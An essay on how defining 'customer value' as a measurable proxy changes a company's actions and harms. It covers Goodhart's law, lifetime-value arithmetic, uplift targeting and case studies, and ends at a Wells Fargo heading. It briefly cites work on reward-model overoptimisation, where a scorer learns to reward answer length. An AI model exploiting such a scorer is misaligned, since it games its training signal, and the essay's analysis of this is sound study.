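# Proxy objectives for "customer value": how the definition changes the action and the harm

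## Two meanings of customer value, and why measures of it fail

In marketing and management, "customer value" can mean either what a customer gains from a product or service or what a company gains from having that customer. Companies use sales staff, pricing models, recommendation systems and, lately, AI agents to raise it. Before any of them can do so, somebody has to replace the phrase with a number, such as orders per customer or expected profit over the years. Different numbers lead to different actions, some of which hurt customers while others hurt the company.

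A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. An optimiser is anything that searches for actions that raise the proxy, such as a sales force or a piece of software. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once an optimiser tries to raise it.

### Value to the customer and value of the customer

Marketing scholars have never agreed on what customer value is. Graf and Maas (2008), in *Customer value from a customer perspective*, reviewed the literature and found two lines of research that use the term. One studies value as the customer perceives it, mostly as a trade-off between benefits and sacrifices. Price is a sacrifice, and some authors add the trouble of buying and using the product and the risk of choosing the wrong one. The other line studies how attractive a customer is to the company.

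"Customer value" can mean value *to* the customer or value *of* the customer. The first is what the customer gains from a product or service, after subtracting its price and trouble. The second is what the company gains from having that customer. *Managing Customers as Investments*, a 2005 book for managers by Gupta and Lehmann, treats value to the customer as the company's investment and value of the customer as the return on it. The book sorts customers into four groups: "star customers", who get a lot and give a lot; "lost causes", who get little and give little; "free riders", who get a lot and give little; and "vulnerable customers", who give a lot and get little. Any customer whom a company harms at a profit belongs to the vulnerable group.

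The meaning of an instruction such as "maximise customer value" tends to shift from value to the customer to value of the customer without anybody deciding that it should. A chief executive may well mean better products. But the analyst who has to turn the instruction into a target works from the company's database, which records orders, payments, returns and cancellation dates, but not how much use customers got out of a purchase or whether they regretted it. So the target becomes some function of payments, and it keeps the name "customer value". A textbook chapter, Pearson's *Creating Long-term Loyalty Relationships*, makes the same shift on a single page. It opens by asking what customer value is and how companies can deliver it. A caption then reports that the loyalty programme of Harrah's, a casino company whose winnings at the tables are its guests' monetary losses, "has significantly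 increased customer value to the firm".

The usual defence is that the two quantities rise together, because customers pay for what they find worth having. In a similar spirit, Kumar and Reinartz (2016), in *Creating Enduring Customer Value*, call customer value "a dual concept" in which the company creates value as customers perceive it and customers give value in return. Their later textbook chapter, *Concepts of Customer Value* (2018), says more bluntly that companies must create value for customers while "extracting enough value from them". The defence assumes the view of exchange that Graf and Maas find at the root of marketing theory, in which competent people trade voluntarily and everyone expects to gain. The argument is good when customers can judge what they are getting and can leave, but weaker when they misjudge the product, find leaving a nuisance, or cannot easily stop using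 it.

### Three measures of what a customer is worth

Purchase frequency is the number of orders, visits or products per customer in a period. It is the easiest of the common measures to collect but also the crudest, because a customer who places ten orders and returns nine still scores ten.

Yearly contribution margin is the revenue from a customer in a year minus the cost of that customer's goods, deliveries, returns and help desk calls. It only covers results up to the end of the year, so an action that brings in money in November but drives the customer away in January looks like a success.

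Customer lifetime value is the discounted sum of everything the company expects to earn from the customer. The simplest version needs three inputs. The yearly amount is m. The retention rate r is the probability that a customer stays for another year. The discount rate d reflects that money later is worth less than money now, so that 100 due in a year counts as 100/(1 + d) today. If the first payment comes now, the company has m for certain. In a year's time the customer is still there with probability r, which adds m·r/(1 + d). The year after adds m·r²/(1 + d)², and so on. Each term is the one before it multiplied by r/(1 + d), and the endless sum comes to

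CLV = m(1 + d) / (1 + d − r).

With m = 100, r = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the customer is worth about 367. Raising r to 0.9 increases this to 550, the same effect as earning 50% more from the customer every year. So anyone who optimises lifetime value has a strong reason to stop customers from leaving. But the formula does not distinguish customers who stay because they love the product from those who stay because they cannot find the cancellation page.

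The formula's result depends on two conventions. The first is whether m is revenue or margin. A customer who pays 100 a year and causes 110 in costs has positive lifetime revenue but a negative lifetime margin. The second is when the first payment is counted. Some textbooks put it at the end of the first year and count it only if the customer has stayed, which lowers the result by exactly m.

Another assumption is that r, the retention rate, is one number. Analysts usually estimate it by dividing the number of customers who stayed by the number who could have left. Fader and Hardie (2012) show this standard calculation for a company with several yearly intakes: 16,569 of 23,965 customers stayed, which gives 0.691. But 6,334 of the newest 10,000 customers stayed (63 percent), compared with 2,604 of the oldest 3,264 (80 percent). The pooled rate therefore overstates retention among the newest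 customers and understates it among the oldest. This makes lifetime value a rough estimate even before anyone tries to increase it. The three measures can also lead to different actions when applied to the same customer records.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually quote a reformulation, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

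Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. It can happen for several unrelated reasons, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

| Variant | What breaks | In a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors | December's top spenders include people who bought one expensive present and will not be back |
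| Extremal | The relation held in the ordinary range and fails far outside it | Frequent buyers are happier buyers, except for those ordering every day, who are resellers and return most of it |
| Causal | Proxy and goal moved together, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal | Loyalty-card holders spend more because keen customers ask for a card; posting one to everybody changes nothing |
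| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims works on the proxy | Staff with a bonus per order split one basket into three |

Regressional and extremal failures can occur even when the shop only picks names from a list, whereas a causal failure requires the shop to intervene. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from the training of language models, where a program scores the model's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the program may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

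Adversarial failures need a second party. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the best-known story of such a failure, in which British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

The variants often occur together, but some are easier to anticipate than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest to overcome, because ordinary probability theory shows how to correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the behaviour changes sharply once the optimiser moves beyond the range of the available data.

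In the regressional case, a customer's score can be corrected for noise. Suppose the score is true worth plus noise, and that the two are independent and each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If a customer scores 4, the expected contributions of worth and noise are equal, because both have the same distribution and only their sum has been observed. These contributions must add up to 4, so the customer's expected worth is 2.

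That argument needs the two distributions to be the same. Equal means and variances are enough only if both distributions are known to have the same shape, as when both are normal. If both are normal but the noise has a different variance, the expected worth is the score times the variance of worth divided by the total variance. With a worth variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, the customer who scores 4 has an expected worth of only 1.

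A shop that takes its scores at face value and pays 3 to win over a customer who scores 4 will lose 1 on average. But a customer who scores 4 can still be expected to be worth twice as much as one who scores 2, so it remains sensible to pursue high scorers once the shop has halved its expectations. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects because it applies to every inexact measure. It is also mild, because the shop gets less than it expected but doesn't harm its goal by continuing to pursue high scorers.

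### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Shrinking a score does not help when the proxy omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. A principal (the user, designer or company for whom a system acts) cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The optimiser pushes the proxy as high as resources allow, and nobody revises the proxy along the way.

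They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could cut it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of the squares of the four cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation the designer's total utility rises at first, flattens out and then drops, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. The end points can be checked by hand if no attribute can fall below zero. Total utility is highest, at 20, with 5 of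 each attribute. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two. Moving from the first arrangement to the second raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 and lowers total utility from 20 to 14.1.

A further theorem gives two conditions that together make the loss certain. The first is, roughly, that nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever while staying within the budget and above a given level of utility. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy eventually pushes the principal's utility below any level, however low.

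*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, argues that companies should worry about this less than the theorem suggests at first sight, because the result depends heavily on the clause about falling far enough. Neth takes two goods that count equally, with a budget that allows at most about 4.25 of either one alone, and lets the optimiser push only one of them. Starting from 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Starting from 3 of each, it falls from 6 to 4.25. The proxy and the end point are the same in both cases, but there was more to lose in the second. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition rules out any utility function with a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can get. This condition is a poor fit for a company whose owners can lose no more than they put in.

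Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, is easier to apply than compactness, the condition in the original theorem, because it is often obvious whether it holds. It holds if something outside the proxy is above its minimum today, and if losing all of it would leave the principal worse off than now, whatever happened to everything else. Optimising the proxy to the end then makes things worse than doing nothing. For example, a shop that counts only orders could ask whether it has a reputation for honest descriptions, and whether losing that reputation entirely would leave it worse off than now, whatever else happened.

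Both versions concern the long run, in models with no uncertainty, no rival and an optimiser that never stops. A promotion with a fixed end date may never get near the bad region.

### When the top scores are the wrong ones

A proxy can also measure the right thing, with an error that averages zero, and still be misleading among the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model, in which the proxy is the sum of the goal and an error, and examines what happens as selection narrows to the very highest scores. The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly large values of the goal and of the error become rare.

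If the error and the goal are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection tightens, and the average value of the goal keeps rising. The result can be different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. A shop's customer score might have such errors if it is off by pennies for most people and by thousands for the occasional fraudster or mistyped order. If true worth also has a ceiling and the error is independent of it, then as the shop becomes more selective, the average worth of the customers it picks first rises and then falls back to the average of customers picked at random, because the highest scores come from huge errors that are unrelated to worth.

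On the way down, higher-scoring customers within the top slice tend to be worth less. A low-worth customer needs a slightly larger error than a high-worth customer to clear a high bar. The errors in this result follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the overshoot is proportional to the error needed. Low-worth customers who clear the bar therefore tend to overshoot it further and get higher scores.

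A high overall correlation between a measure and the goal gives little protection when selecting only the top scorers. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, if the correlation is 0.9, selecting anything narrower than about the top half can already be counterproductive. To pick the top 1 percent safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. If the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the result reverses and the measure is excellent at the very top. So a company would need to know which tail is heavier, which is hard to learn from the ordinary customers who make up most of its data.

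As long as the error is independent of the goal, the worst outcome in these examples is that selection achieves nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where selection does unlimited damage because the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi study another form of dependence, in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and find that selection drives the goal to its minimum. For normal distributions, they find that dependence changes little, provided that the goal varies more than the error. When spending is used to measure what gamblers get out of betting, the error plausibly follows the harmful pattern, since spending overstates the benefit most for the people who are doing worst.

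El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose users drift towards whatever they have already consumed. The designers' measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, which most companies would consider good. The setting with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available setting scored 56,539 on true satisfaction. This toy model is not compelling evidence about real platforms, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present it as such. It does show that a test on past data can look fine even when the product changes the people who use it.

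### Is a simple metric always a loss?

Philosophers have argued about a broader version of the problem. C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when simplified metrics replace complex values. For example, a department that cared about good research starts to care about citation counts. According to Neth, Nguyen thinks this is bad because the metric distorts the values people care about.

Despite its title, *Against Proxy Optimization* accepts some use of proxies. Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases, and doubts only that distortion is enough to show that a proxy shouldn't be used. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, but it also lets people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. A shop with a million customers, for example, cannot interview each of them about their lives. The question is then when the harm from simplifying outweighs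 the benefit.

Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss from using a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best achievable outcome and the one the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between today's situation and the one the proxy leads to. In the example with two goods, starting with 2 of each, the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is slightly negative, so the proxy improves slightly on today's situation but misses most of the possible gain. The company should pay to measure the true goal if that costs less than the ideal loss, but if it costs more, the crude metric may be the right choice.

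On this account, optimizing a simple metric falls short of the ideal whenever the best outcome needs some of what the metric omits, but it need not make things worse than they are now. Neth concludes that proxies may be acceptable "if you don't optimize too hard", and he thinks the formal results support Nguyen's suspicion of metrics under pressure. That seems right about outcomes, but it does not address the part of Nguyen's complaint that concerns the people doing the measuring. Neth's advice to stop once things get worse requires someone to notice the decline, and a manager who has come to want high retention for its own sake will not look for the good that the metric omits.

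### Proxy failure and conflict of interest

All of these results measure harm against the goals of whoever chose the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relation between the proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal could be either the user or the company. Customers can therefore be badly off even when nothing has failed in the sense of these theorems.

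Proxy failure occurs when the measure rises while the goal of the party that chose it suffers. When the staff split baskets into three orders, the order count goes up and the company pays bonuses for nothing. It would change the measure if it knew. In a conflict of interest, the measure serves the party that chose it and harms someone whose interests it leaves out. Suppose that a company buries its cancellation page and r goes from 0.8 to 0.9. Lifetime value really does rise by half, so there is no error to correct, and a more accurate model would only help the company identify more precisely which customers to trap.

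Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers both situations. An attribute outside the proxy falls to its minimum because it competes for resources with the attributes inside, and the proof never uses the assumption that the principal values it. If value to the customer is outside the proxy and costs money to provide, a strong optimiser will reduce it to its minimum whether or not the company values it.

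An omission is not always an oversight. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the objectives that designers give to machines with contracts, which also leave most things out. Contracts are usually incomplete because a complete one would be impossible or too expensive to write, but economists have also proposed that a party may leave a gap strategically, because it benefits from the gap.

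Proxy failures and conflicts of interest need different remedies. A company with a proxy failure has its own reasons to measure better, and needs information more than supervision. In a conflict of interest, the pressure has to come from customers who can leave, from a regulator, or from a constraint that the optimiser may not violate, however much doing so would raise the proxy score.

The distinction is less clear in real cases, mostly because harm to customers can later hurt the company through lost trade or a fine. Lost trade is fair evidence of proxy failure, since customers' own decisions set back the company's goal. A fine is weaker evidence, because if every penalty counted, any profitable abuse would be classed as a measurement error once a regulator penalized it.

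## One shop, three definitions, three different actions

A hypothetical online shop sells coffee and kitchen equipment and wants to raise customer value. It knows every customer's yearly figures and retention rate exactly, so if two measures lead to different actions, it is only because they define customer value differently. Every lifetime value below comes from the lifetime-value formula with a discount rate of 10% a year (d = 0.10).

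### Which customer comes first

Ana buys a £5 bag of coffee most weeks. Ben orders four machines a year and sends some back, and the shop loses money on him after refunding, collecting and repacking them. Cara buys two expensive presents a year, which earn the shop a good profit, but only half of customers like her come back the following year.

| | Orders a year | Revenue a year | Margin a year | Retention rate | Lifetime revenue | Lifetime margin |
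|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | £200 | £20 | 0.9 | £1,100 | £110 |
| Ben | 4 | £400 | −£20 | 0.8 | £1,467 | −£73 |
| Cara | 2 | £180 | £90 | 0.5 | £330 | £165 |

Suppose the shop has one place left in a scheme that gives its best customers faster support and early access to sales. Ana gets the place if "best" means most orders, Ben if it means most lifetime revenue, and Cara if it means most margin this year.

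Including Ben in the scheme is the expensive mistake. If it pleases him enough to raise his retention rate to 0.9, his lifetime revenue rises to £2,200, but the shop's lifetime loss on him grows from £73 to £110.

Cara also ranks first by lifetime margin, but her lead is much smaller. She earns the shop 4.5 times as much as Ana this year but only 1.5 times as much over a lifetime, because Ana is likely to stay longer. Ana would overtake her with a retention rate of 0.97.

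### What to do about Ana

The shop has four ideas for Ana. The first, (a), is a stream of app notifications that nudge her to order smaller amounts more often. She spends the same £200 on the same coffee, but it arrives in 60 parcels instead of 40. Each order costs £1 to deliver, so the 20 extra parcels use up the shop's whole £20 margin.

Idea (b) is an automatic coffee subscription that Ana can cancel only by phone. It costs the shop £8 a year to run, including the phone line. Idea (c) is a 10% price rise, after which she orders 10% less. Idea (d) is a monthly bulk pack, which gives her the same coffee in 12 deliveries and saves her £30 a year.

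| Action | Orders a year | Revenue a year | Margin a year | Retention rate | Lifetime revenue | Lifetime margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | £200 | £20 | 0.90 | £1,100 | £110 |
| (a) Nudges to split orders | 60 | £200 | £0 | 0.90 | £1,100 | £0 |
| (b) Subscription that is hard to cancel | 40 | £200 | £12 | 0.97 | £1,692 | £102 |
| (c) 10% price rise | 36 | £198 | £36 | 0.85 | £871 | £158 |
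| (d) Bulk pack | 12 | £170 | £18 | 0.95 | £1,247 | £132 |

The shop chooses the nudges if it maximises purchase frequency, the subscription if it maximises lifetime revenue, and the price rise if it maximises yearly margin. None of these measures leads it to choose the bulk pack, which is the best of the four actions for Ana. The bulk pack scores by far the lowest on purchase frequency.

If the shop's owners want long-run profit, then lifetime margin is a fair statement of their goal, and the nudges are a clear proxy failure. The shop gives up all its profit on Ana to raise its order count, and Ana has to take in 20 more parcels.

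The subscription is also a proxy failure, though a narrow one. It raises lifetime revenue by £592 but lowers lifetime margin by about £8, so the owners lose a little and Ana is stuck with a subscription she may not want. This result depends entirely on the £8 running cost. If the scheme cost less than £7 a year, it would be more profitable than leaving Ana alone. If it cost £1, its lifetime margin would be £161, the highest in the table. The subscription would then be a conflict of interest rather than a proxy failure, with the same effect on Ana.

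On these figures, the price rise puts the shop's interests in conflict with Ana's. The shop gains £16 a year, while Ana's 36 remaining orders cost her £18 more than they used to and she goes without the other four. Better measurement would not protect her, because the shop would raise the price whether it was maximising yearly or lifetime margin.

Unlike the other three, the bulk pack saves resources, cutting delivery costs by £28. Ana receives all of that saving plus £2 of the shop's margin, so the pack looks slightly worse than doing nothing on this year's accounts.

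### How far ahead the shop looks

The bulk pack earns £18 a year against £20 for doing nothing, but it keeps Ana as a customer for longer, so its lifetime earnings are higher, at £132 against £110. A manager has to look at least six years ahead to see this, because over the first five years the pack is still slightly behind, at £69 against £70.

*The Value of a Lifetime*, a business school article from Darden Ideas to Action, says some companies calculate lifetime value over only four or five years, in case a new technology or competitor upsets the forecast. It warns that this can leave out more than a third of the full value. A five-year limit leaves out 37% of Ana's lifetime margin if the shop does nothing and 48% if it offers the bulk pack. The limit therefore most undervalues actions that pay off through loyalty.

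So a longer horizon helps Ana, at least compared with doing nothing, but the price rise still gives the highest lifetime margin, at £158. That figure is based on the higher price lowering Ana's retention rate to 0.85. If the rate fell below 0.80, the bulk pack would give a higher margin. Retention estimates can easily be wrong by that much, and the pooled rate in Fader and Hardie's example was off by more.

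The choice also depends on the discount rate. A shop maximising lifetime margin prefers the bulk pack to the price rise at rates below 5%, but below 1% it prefers the subscription to both. With no discounting, the price rise earns £240, the bulk pack £360 and the subscription £400. A lower rate gives more weight to retention, even when the customer is trapped, so a more patient shop is not always better for Ana.

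An optimiser would also try ideas beyond the four in the table. If the pack saved Ana £26 instead of £30 and she stayed just as loyal, it would earn the shop £161 over a lifetime, more than the price rise would. The optimiser would then try a saving of £20, then £10, and keep cutting until she became noticeably more likely to leave. Ana's interests affect lifetime margin only through her retention rate, so they count only to the extent that she notices what she is getting and can go elsewhere.

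### Ranking real customers

Venkatesan and Kumar (2004) tested the first kind of choice, which customers to select, in *A Customer Lifetime Value Framework for Customer Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy*. They used a large multinational firm's transaction records to rank its customers in four ways: by past revenue, past customer value (the profit a customer has already brought in), expected length of the relationship and lifetime value. Then they compared the later sales, costs and profits of the customers at the top of each list.

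According to the summary that the two published with MarketingProfs, the top 5% of customers by lifetime value brought in about twice the net profit of the top 5% by past revenue, 1.3 times that of the top 5% by expected length, and 1.1 times that of the top 5% by past customer value. If the lifetime-value list earns 100, the past-revenue list earns 50 and the past-profit list 91. Most of the improvement over revenue therefore comes from subtracting costs, and forecasting adds a smaller amount. Ranking by revenue ignores those costs, which is the same mistake as putting Ben first. At this firm, choosing by lifetime value instead of the other measures was worth an average of $40,000 for each customer in the top 5%.

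IBM made a similar change in a 2005 pilot with about 35,000 customers. According to Darden Ideas to Action, its previous profitability score ignored the cost of serving each customer. Switching to lifetime value led IBM to shift marketing effort between customers, which changed the treatment of 14% of them without changing the total budget. Revenue rose by about $20 million, a tenfold increase. The article describes no control group, so some of that increase may have had other causes. It also reports the success in revenue, which leaves out costs, the same omission the new score was meant to fix.

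Both cases show that the definition changes which customers are selected, but not that the company's attention made those customers more profitable. The best customers might have bought just as much without it. Venkatesan and Kumar found that contacting customers beyond a certain point can make them buy less often, and that people react worse to too much contact from salespeople than to too much post.

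### Predicted level and uplift

Lifetime value, past revenue and the risk of leaving are all levels, meaning predictions of how a customer will behave. Uplift is the difference between an outcome with an action and the same outcome without it. The table gives Ana's lifetime margin as £110 if the shop does nothing and £132 with the bulk pack, an uplift of £22.

A real company never sees both figures for the same person, because it either sent that person the offer or didn't. It has to estimate uplift by comparing similar people who were sent the offer with those who weren't, ideally after choosing the recipients at random.

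The difference matters most in campaigns against churn (customers leaving). A common approach is to predict who is most likely to leave and send those people an offer. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) points out that some of them are "lost causes", who will leave whatever the company does. (Gupta and Lehmann use the phrase in a different sense.) Others are "sleeping dogs", who leave because the company contacted them. The offer is only worth sending to "persuadables", who stay if they get it and leave if they don't.

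A badly chosen staff target can cause the opposite error. If a company judges its retention desk by how many of the people it contacts end up staying, the desk scores best by contacting "sure things", who were going to stay anyway. The company then spends its retention budget without keeping any additional customers.

Many sleeping dogs turned up in a randomised experiment with about 65,000 mobile phone customers, reported in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016). The phone company encouraged some customers to switch plans, hoping that they would stay longer. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, churn was 10% among the customers who got the recommendation and 6% among the others. Ascarza's explanation is that the message made some people notice how much they were spending. Seeing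 the details of a new plan may have been enough to send others to a competitor.

The campaign was clearly bad for the company, but it is less clear that the customers who left were worse off. Churn was highest among people with irregular or falling usage and large charges for exceeding their allowance, who could well gain from reviewing what they pay. A company that learns from this experiment will stop sending them the message. Targeting by uplift then corrects a proxy failure by withholding the information from the customers who have most to gain from it.

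Ascarza compared the two ways of targeting in *Retention Futility* (2018), using two further field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal letter for some members, and a mobile company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza estimated from the results how strongly different kinds of customer respond, then worked out what churn would have been if the companies had targeted by response instead of by risk.

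Targeting by response lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting by risk, according to the prize committee's statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023). Sometimes, offers to the customers most likely to leave raised churn. These comparisons are between hypothetical campaigns, but they rest on random assignment, so they are much stronger evidence than ordinary sales records.

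*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a similar pattern at an e-commerce company that sent messages about extra services to customers with low retention scores, meaning a low predicted chance of staying. In a randomised experiment, the message had almost no effect on customers with high retention scores, who would stay anyway, and tended to do harm among those with low scores. Sending it only to the 6.5% of customers with the highest estimated uplift gave a retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than the old rule.

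It was also 3.9% higher than with no messages, which implies that the old rule beat sending nothing by about 1.5%. That fits poorly with the finding that the message tended to drive away the customers the old rule selected, so the exact size of the gain is doubtful.

Measuring uplift still requires choosing an outcome. An offer that persuades Ben to stay has a positive uplift in retention but a negative one in profit. Lemmens and Gupta's *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the extra profit an offer brings after subtracting its cost. It also trains the prediction model to give the most weight to the costliest mistakes. In two field experiments, this approach led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

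The choice of outcome is a business decision, and some companies make it openly. Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, used to run contests in which users paid to enter a team of real athletes and could win prizes. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusted the size of the contests each user saw. It maximised a weighted sum of three uplifts, with a weight of 1.0 on revenue and 0.5 each on short-term engagement and a proxy for long-term retention.

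"Revenue" here means the total entry fees users paid. It rose by 0.42% in a test on 6 million users and by 0.51% after the full launch, while the number of daily users did not change significantly. So the uplift method worked as intended, and about the same number of people paid slightly more to play. The paper's abstract also claims better user satisfaction, but the live test results cover only revenue and daily users, so they don't show whether the extra spending made anyone happier.

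### Short-sighted and patient policies

The horizon also changes what real companies do. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In the first, with about 45,000 subscribers, the newspaper emailed some of them that it had cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Each discount given to a subscriber who would have stayed anyway costs the paper about $15.50 in revenue. Any return comes mostly after the eight weeks, so a newspaper that judged the campaign by revenue during the discount would have little reason to run it.

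Waiting three years to find out which subscribers are worth a discount is impractical. Yang and colleagues instead use older records to learn how a subscriber's revenue and reading over six months predict long-term revenue. They apply that prediction to the people in the experiment and use the results to choose whom to target. When the real outcomes came in, their policy performed about as well as one trained directly on those outcomes, and better than one trained on short-term measures.

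A second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers, used the policy with some random variation and tried six offers, including a thank-you email and a $20 gift card. Yang and colleagues estimate that the approach added $4–5 million in revenue over three years across both experiments. Revenue is a reasonable target here because serving another digital subscriber costs the newspaper almost nothing, so revenue and margin are nearly the same.

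"Lifetime value" can also mean something much narrower. In *Exploit Customer Life-time Value with Memoryless Experiments*, Zhang, Zhao and Huzhang (2022) at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, define it as the number of times a customer clicks on an app's push messages before turning them off. They use the ordinary undiscounted formula, which divides the expected clicks per round by the probability of losing the customer in that round. A customer who mutes the app but keeps shopping counts as lost.

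The lifetime policy accounts for the risk that a message during a meeting may lead the customer to switch off all later ones. The short-sighted policy ignores this risk and picks the sending times with the highest click rate. In one simulation on past data, the lifetime policy got fewer clicks per message than the short-sighted policy (0.37 versus 0.41), but customers received more messages before leaving (2.2 versus 1.5), so total clicks per customer were higher (0.82 versus 0.61).

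In a one-month live test, the lifetime policy brought 10.1% more clicks and 5.1% more sales than the short-sighted one. The 10% revenue gain claimed in the paper's introduction matches the figure for clicks. Here the longer horizon probably helped customers too, since the company gained by not annoying them.

In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a short-sighted policy and a lifetime policy for sending the same coupons. They work at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, and use 68 weeks of data from a ride-hailing platform with millions of active riders. Each week, every rider is placed in one of eight stages, based on whether they score high or low on three measures: how recently they last rode, how many rides they took and how much they spent over the past 28 days. "Champions" score high on all three and "dormant" riders score low on all three. "New" riders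 have ridden recently but have taken few rides and spent little. The only decision is whether to send a rider a coupon that week.

Ramachandiran and colleagues first estimate, for each stage, how a coupon changes the business a rider brings in that week and the rider's chance of moving to another stage. The company had not handed out past coupons at random, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of a coupon with the reasons for sending it. They therefore estimate how likely each rider was to get or not get a coupon, and give more weight to riders for whom what happened was unlikely. For example, if frequent riders were nearly always given coupons, the few who received none get more weight, because each represents many other frequent riders.

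A coupon nearly tripled that week's business from "hibernating" riders, who had spent a lot but had ridden rarely and not recently. It made little difference to champions. Among "promising" riders, who had spent a lot and ridden recently but seldom, a coupon more than doubled the chance of becoming a champion. The extra business from hibernating riders shows up immediately, while much of the benefit of turning promising riders into champions comes later.

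The next step is to search for the lifetime policy, which has the highest discounted total of any policy that sends no more coupons than the company sent in the past. The short-sighted policy uses the same estimates and limit but counts only the current week. It favours dormant riders, whose immediate response is largest. The lifetime policy sends more coupons to new riders, who bring in less this week but may develop a habit.

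By the paper's estimates, the lifetime policy yields 19% more lifetime value than the company's past practice and 8% more than the short-sighted policy. The short-sighted policy would therefore beat past practice by about 10%. More than half of the 19% gain would come from sending coupons to people whose behaviour they change this week, and the rest from looking further ahead.

The 8% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison uses the quantity that the lifetime policy maximises. The short-sighted policy should do better on business brought in this week. The "lifetime" horizon is also short, because the calculation multiplies the value of future business by 0.9 for every week of delay. The first seven weeks therefore carry more than half of the total weight, and business a year away counts for less than half a percent of its value. The invented shop's yearly margin effectively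 covers a longer period than this "lifetime" value.

Nobody has yet tried the policy on riders. Ramachandiran and colleagues learned it from the first 52 weeks of data and evaluated it with a model estimated from the last 16. This guards against a policy that fits only the quirks of one period, but not against an error that affects both. If the company had chosen coupon recipients for reasons missing from the data, both models would be wrong in the same direction and the policy would look better than it is. The researchers acknowledge that their correction cannot remove this kind of bias, and they recommend a live test against past practice.

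The policy's target is "a blended business value metric", which the paper does not define further. It could be revenue, margin or some mixture of rides and spending, and the shop example shows that the choice of definition can change the action. Riders' savings are not a separate part of the metric. Because the number of coupons is capped, the policy can improve on that metric only by moving coupons from some riders to others. Those who lose coupons include champions and loyalists, who received relatively more in the past and mostly ride anyway. British insurers have taken similar reasoning further by charging loyal customers more.

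The method lets a company limit such effects by adding constraints, such as a cap on how often anyone receives a promotion or a guaranteed minimum for particular groups. The calculation also shows how much lifetime value the company gives up by respecting each constraint. A manager can use that figure to argue that protecting a group of riders costs little, or to work out how much the company would earn by dropping the protection.

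## Number of products per customer: Wells Fargo

If the coffee shop counted orders, it would send Ana the same coffee in more parcels. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, made a similar mistake for about fifteen years by treating the number of products a household held, such as current accounts, savings accounts and cards, as a sign of a good customer relationship. Its branch staff, the optimiser in this case, found ways to raise the count that had nothing to do with what customers wanted.

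### Why the bank counted products

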